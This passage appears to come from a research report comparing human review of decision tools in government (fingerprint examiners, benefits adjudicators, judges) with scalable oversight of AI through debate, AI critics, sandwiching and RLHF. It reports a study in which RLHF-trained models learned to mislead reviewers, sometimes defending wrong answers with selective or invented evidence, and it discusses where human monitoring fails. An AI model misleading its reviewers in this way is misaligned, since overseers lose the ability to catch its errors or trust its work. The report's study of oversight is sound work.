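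How readily officials defer to a tool depends greatly on what they are held accountable for. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who expects blame only for overrides that turn out to be wrong will follow advice she believes is wrong. The students had to answer for their accuracy, so following a wrong instruction was no safer than ignoring a right one. A supervisor could achieve something similar by picking a few cases at random each month, including some where the official agreed with the tool, and asking her to explain what she checked.

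### A second reviewer who sees neither answer

A second reviewer is most useful when she knows neither what the tool recommended nor what her colleague decided. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested something close to this with 169 fingerprint examiners, many of whom worked for public agencies. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints, and several examiners independently judged the same pairs. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. A second independent examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions.

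This is better evidence than the experiments in which pairs worked side by side, because the participants were experts who worked separately. However, they knew they were in a study, and no software had suggested an answer. With an AI tool, the second reviewer would also have to work from the unmarked file.

Examining every case twice would roughly double the work, which few agencies could manage. They could reserve a second examination for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing an asylum seeker from the country, or use it on a random sample to estimate how often reviewers disagree.

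### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how often officials catch a tool's errors is to give them some cases in which its output is known to be wrong. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then tells the screener that the image was a test.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) applied the same idea to fingerprint examiners using an automated search, which compares a crime-scene print with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates, much as Similarity Search does for patents. They inserted 3,680 prepared lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print, which affected how often examiners missed it. Examiners were also more likely to make false matches near the top of the list, sometimes when the right print was further down.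 Because they were working specialists who did not know which cases were tests, the study is unusually good evidence that a ranked list can mislead experts in their own field.

A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that an organisation can run blind tests routinely, although files are harder to fake than fingerprints. Between 2015 and 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 mock samples across several departments. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

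A benefits agency could prepare files with known answers and give the same files to two groups of adjudicators, showing one group a wrong recommendation for each file and the other group none. Suppose each group decides 100 files, and the group shown wrong recommendations gets 30% right while the other gets 60% right. The 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the agency would have clear evidence of over-reliance in the strict sense. At two and a half hours a file, the test would take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 adjudicators.

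The agency would also have to include files with correct recommendations, to find out how many of them adjudicators wrongly change. It would have to intercept every test decision before a payment or letter went out. It should use the results to judge the office rather than individuals, since two files are far too few to rate anyone. The results would apply only to the kinds of error planted in the files. A test using invented citations, for example, would not show whether adjudicators notice that a surgeon's letter is missing.

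## What the findings imply for scalable oversight of AI

AI developers also depend on human reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. When reviewers approve a wrong answer, the training rewards it. Such mistakes become more likely as models write longer programs and answer harder questions, because fewer people can tell whether the output is right.

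Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposals give the reviewer help from AI, so her position is much like that of a benefits adjudicator with a recommendation tool. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

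The main designs differ in what the AI gives the reviewer. In AI critique, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer, and a person decides which are real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person picks the winner. In assisted rating, a person judges the answer with help such as search results, an explanation or a suggested verdict.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

To study the problem before models broadly outperformed experts, Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, a design Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than the participants but worse than experts, so they can use the experts' answers to check whether the participants supervised it well. Participants answered either exam questions or, with a five-minute limit, questions about a long story. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

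| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These figures come from only eight people. Ten took part, but the researchers excluded one person from each task who had done far better than the others without help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model that knows more than any expert would get no such feedback. When participants' combined votes on an exam question showed the highest possible confidence, 19% of the answers were incorrect.

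In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of an AI model, both with access to the story, argued for rival answers, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The judges were right 88% of the time with these debates, 78% when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (the wrong one half the time), and 60% with no help.

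With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. In a debate, the opponent can rebut a misleading argument, but a judge with a single adviser has to find the flaw herself. The judges' only disadvantage, though, was that they didn't have the text, and they could still follow the arguments. Khan and colleagues add that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story to fit its answer.

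In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then compared human and AI reviews of those programs. The AI critic caught many more of the bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. People who started from the AI's critique reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than the AI did. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than the AI's.

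The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem and a second reviewer saw its critique, the reviewer marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people see errors, because the critic had also selected the examples in the first group. But it shows that a critic can help a company choose which approved work to check again.

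*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after training on reviewers' approval. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved their work more often. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after. The equivalent share for programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. Reviewers with more time might have done better, but officials with four minutes per file work under similar pressure.

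### Which kind of help works best for fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help on one realistic task. People judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and the majority view of three specially trained raters served as the right answer.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

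The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote of several people got 71.3% right. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

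Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The figure of about 45% is calculated from the published totals.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
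| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts did about 16 points worse than unaided people (p < 0.001). This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it occurred even though the instructions repeatedly warned people that the AI could mislead them. Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment offered only a small bonus, which left open whether more money would help. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of people who reached 80% accuracy, and over-reliance did not fall.

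People who saw only search results and quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. The evidence that they did better overall is weaker (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one difference that large. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference. Neither did a debate between two versions of the AI's output, but the debate gave people twice as much text as any other kind of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

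The benefit of quotations also faded. In a follow-up, people with quotations decided the difficult sentences by majority vote, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. But people who had practised in earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, practised people reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain. Showing practised people everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An experienced official might likewise gain little from help that improves a newcomer's work.

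### Broader tests in 2026

Jain also led two studies in 2026 that covered more kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Giving people the cases where the AI was least confident raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. On questions about whether someone was being deceptive, the AI's confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was right.

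Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Unaided groups of three, deciding by majority vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model sometimes erred on different questions, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between the two answers. On average, even the best-performing rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources alone.

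AI help barely changed people's overall accuracy, but it changed which questions they got right. Some people saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided groups. On questions that Sonnet got right, groups with this help were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided groups. People with this help also recognised only 81.2% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 89.7% for people without it. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, produced a similar pattern.

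Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Sonnet could also search the web for some questions when it answered them for the comparison, but not when it helped people, so its wrong answers in the comparison were not always the ones people saw. Still, the pattern matches the fact-checking experiment, in which AI verdicts did the most harm where people's corrections were most valuable.

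### Checking is easier than producing

Every design that gives reviewers AI help assumes that they can check an answer more easily than they could produce one. The best evidence for this from government is the Los Angeles default judgment trial, in which law students with an AI assistant confirmed dates and balances faster and more accurately. The trial was randomised and used real court files, so it is good evidence about checking facts that appear on a particular page.

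The assistant helped less with changes in a debt's ownership, which take more reasoning. The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it may fail altogether for patent searches, because an examiner can confirm that no better document exists only by searching again. It also does not hold for risk scores, which nobody can check at the hearing.

The debate experiment fits this pattern. Judges who could not read the story did well when software had already done much of the checking by verifying the quotations. If an AI's argument depends on a long chain of reasoning instead of a source, the government evidence gives little reason to expect a reviewer to check it quickly.

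### Reviewers notice what the assistant leaves out

A critique covers only the faults the critic found, and a debate covers only the points the debaters raised. The strongest evidence from public agencies about omissions is Dror and colleagues' finding that the order of a computer's list affected how often fingerprint examiners missed the right print. The study is strong evidence about ranked lists but only indirect evidence about missing items, which are presumably harder to notice than items far down a list. The replacement order in Mississippi, which kept a false citation that the state's lawyers may not have listed, is a single example from a court.

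The oversight experiments suggest the same thing. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors who received an AI critique of code often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The contractors may have had little to add, but the result is also consistent with people editing the AI's list instead of searching the code afresh.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* provides a clearer example. An AI divided each task into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. When the task was to decide whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation, the smaller questions were about the conversation's subject, such as gardening, rather than the deception. This help did not improve accuracy on any of the three sets of deception questions. A reviewer can answer every smaller question correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive.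 Of the four assumptions, this one has the most evidence against it.

### Reviewers stay alert when errors are rare

Government has produced almost no direct evidence on this assumption, because no agency study has varied how often a tool is wrong and measured how many of its errors officials catch. The main reason for concern is the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is well established in visual search but untested on case files.

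Evidence from courts seems reassuring, but it cannot show how people treat a tool that is nearly always right, because risk scores fail too often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the decline in Virginia and a finding by Stevenson (2018) that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

The error-detection rates in the oversight experiments are probably too high to apply to a model that seldom fails, because frequent errors give people good reason to keep looking. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the difficult sentences. The single adviser in the debate study argued for the wrong answer half the time, and every program in the main tests of AI critique contained a known bug.

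When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can also outnumber the mistakes a reviewer catches. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes, her review lowers accuracy once she wrongly rejects more than about one correct output in 2,000. Review may still be worthwhile if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

### A second check is independent

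Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint study gives the best support for this assumption. It is good evidence about experts who work independently of each other, but the examiners in the study had no suggested answers from software.

The evidence from legal practice on second checks with AI is limited to a few failures, such as that of Mitchell's second AI tool, and these cannot show how often such checks work.

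Shi and colleagues measured this independence more directly. If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, unaided groups would have been right on about 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, the same as their overall accuracy. They were right on only 36.7%, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. Groups that saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on 20.6%. A second AI model was even less independent than people were. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. An unaided person therefore seems to be a more independent check than another AI, but may lose much of that advantage after seeing the first AI's answer.

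### Where the comparison with government fails

Officials often have information that their tools lack, such as what the Dane County judge learned from the police account of each incident. A reviewer of an advanced model may be in the opposite position. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, which used an older Google model, was already more accurate than the typical person checking it. If a model is better at analyzing a program than its reviewer is, she has no separate information that would settle whether the model is right. A second reviewer who works blind may not know the answer either.

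Another difference is that RLHF trains a model on its reviewers' judgments, whereas a bail judge's approval does not change the points system that produces her risk scores. Wen and colleagues found that this training can make a model's errors harder for its reviewers to see. The closest parallel in government is applicants, who can learn what succeeds. Patent applicants choose the words that examiners must interpret, and debt buyers prepare the paperwork that court staff approve. The parallel may become closer as agencies adopt drafting tools, because the language models behind them have often been trained with RLHF.

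Unlike most of the faulty court rulings, most AI output has no opponent with a reason to look for errors. Debate is meant to supply one. The single adviser in Khan and colleagues' study argues unopposed, like a debt buyer when the defendant never appears in court.

Unlike agencies, AI developers can also give the same output to many reviewers, plant errors without putting anyone's benefits at risk, and change the model when they find a fault. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents now carry out chains of actions too long for anyone to approve each step. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is.

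### Inferences for the design of oversight

The government evidence and the oversight experiments together suggest several changes to how developers arrange human review. These suggestions are inferences, since nobody has tested them on reviewers of a model with more knowledge than they have.

A reviewer should probably see the evidence and record her own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. The fact-checking results suggest that this order matters most on difficult cases. If the accuracy figures in that experiment stayed the same as the AI improved, people shown its verdict would be more accurate than people shown only quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than either group. A single reviewer would therefore benefit from the verdict and still improve on the AI only in the narrow range between those two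 figures. Both figures come from individuals working on difficult sentences, so the exact thresholds will differ elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues found that some of the models they trained defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Software should therefore compare each quotation with its source, and the reviewer should be able to search for sources that the AI left out.

Developers should also have people judge a random sample of outputs without AI help and without seeing a colleague's answer. Comparing these blind reviews with assisted ones would show whether the help makes people miss errors they would otherwise catch. Blind reviews would also give reviewers regular practice at working unaided, which seems to have improved accuracy in the fact-checking study. On some tasks, blind reviewers may do no better than chance. The developer would then know that its reviewers depend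 entirely on the AI's help, and that it needs specialists or another way to test the output.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires outputs with known errors. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code, and these were harder to find and more serious than natural bugs, so a developer should test reviewers on both kinds. The test should include omissions as well as false statements, and errors should be rare enough that the test resembles ordinary work. Rare errors make the test slow. If one output in 100 contained a planted error, reviewers would have to check 10,000 outputs to see 100 planted errors, and a catch rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about nine points.

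The result would matter for the Singapore Consensus's proposal to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, because an agent will look reliable if its reviewers miss most of its errors. Before relaxing the requirements, a developer needs to know how many of the agent's errors the reviewers catch.

Developers should send people the cases where human review improves accuracy, but an AI's confidence only partly identifies those cases. In the fact-checking study, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, so no person would have reviewed them. Developers could find some of these errors by adding a random sample of confident cases to the reviewers' work. They should also require a human decision for any irreversible action that could do serious harm, however confident the AI is.
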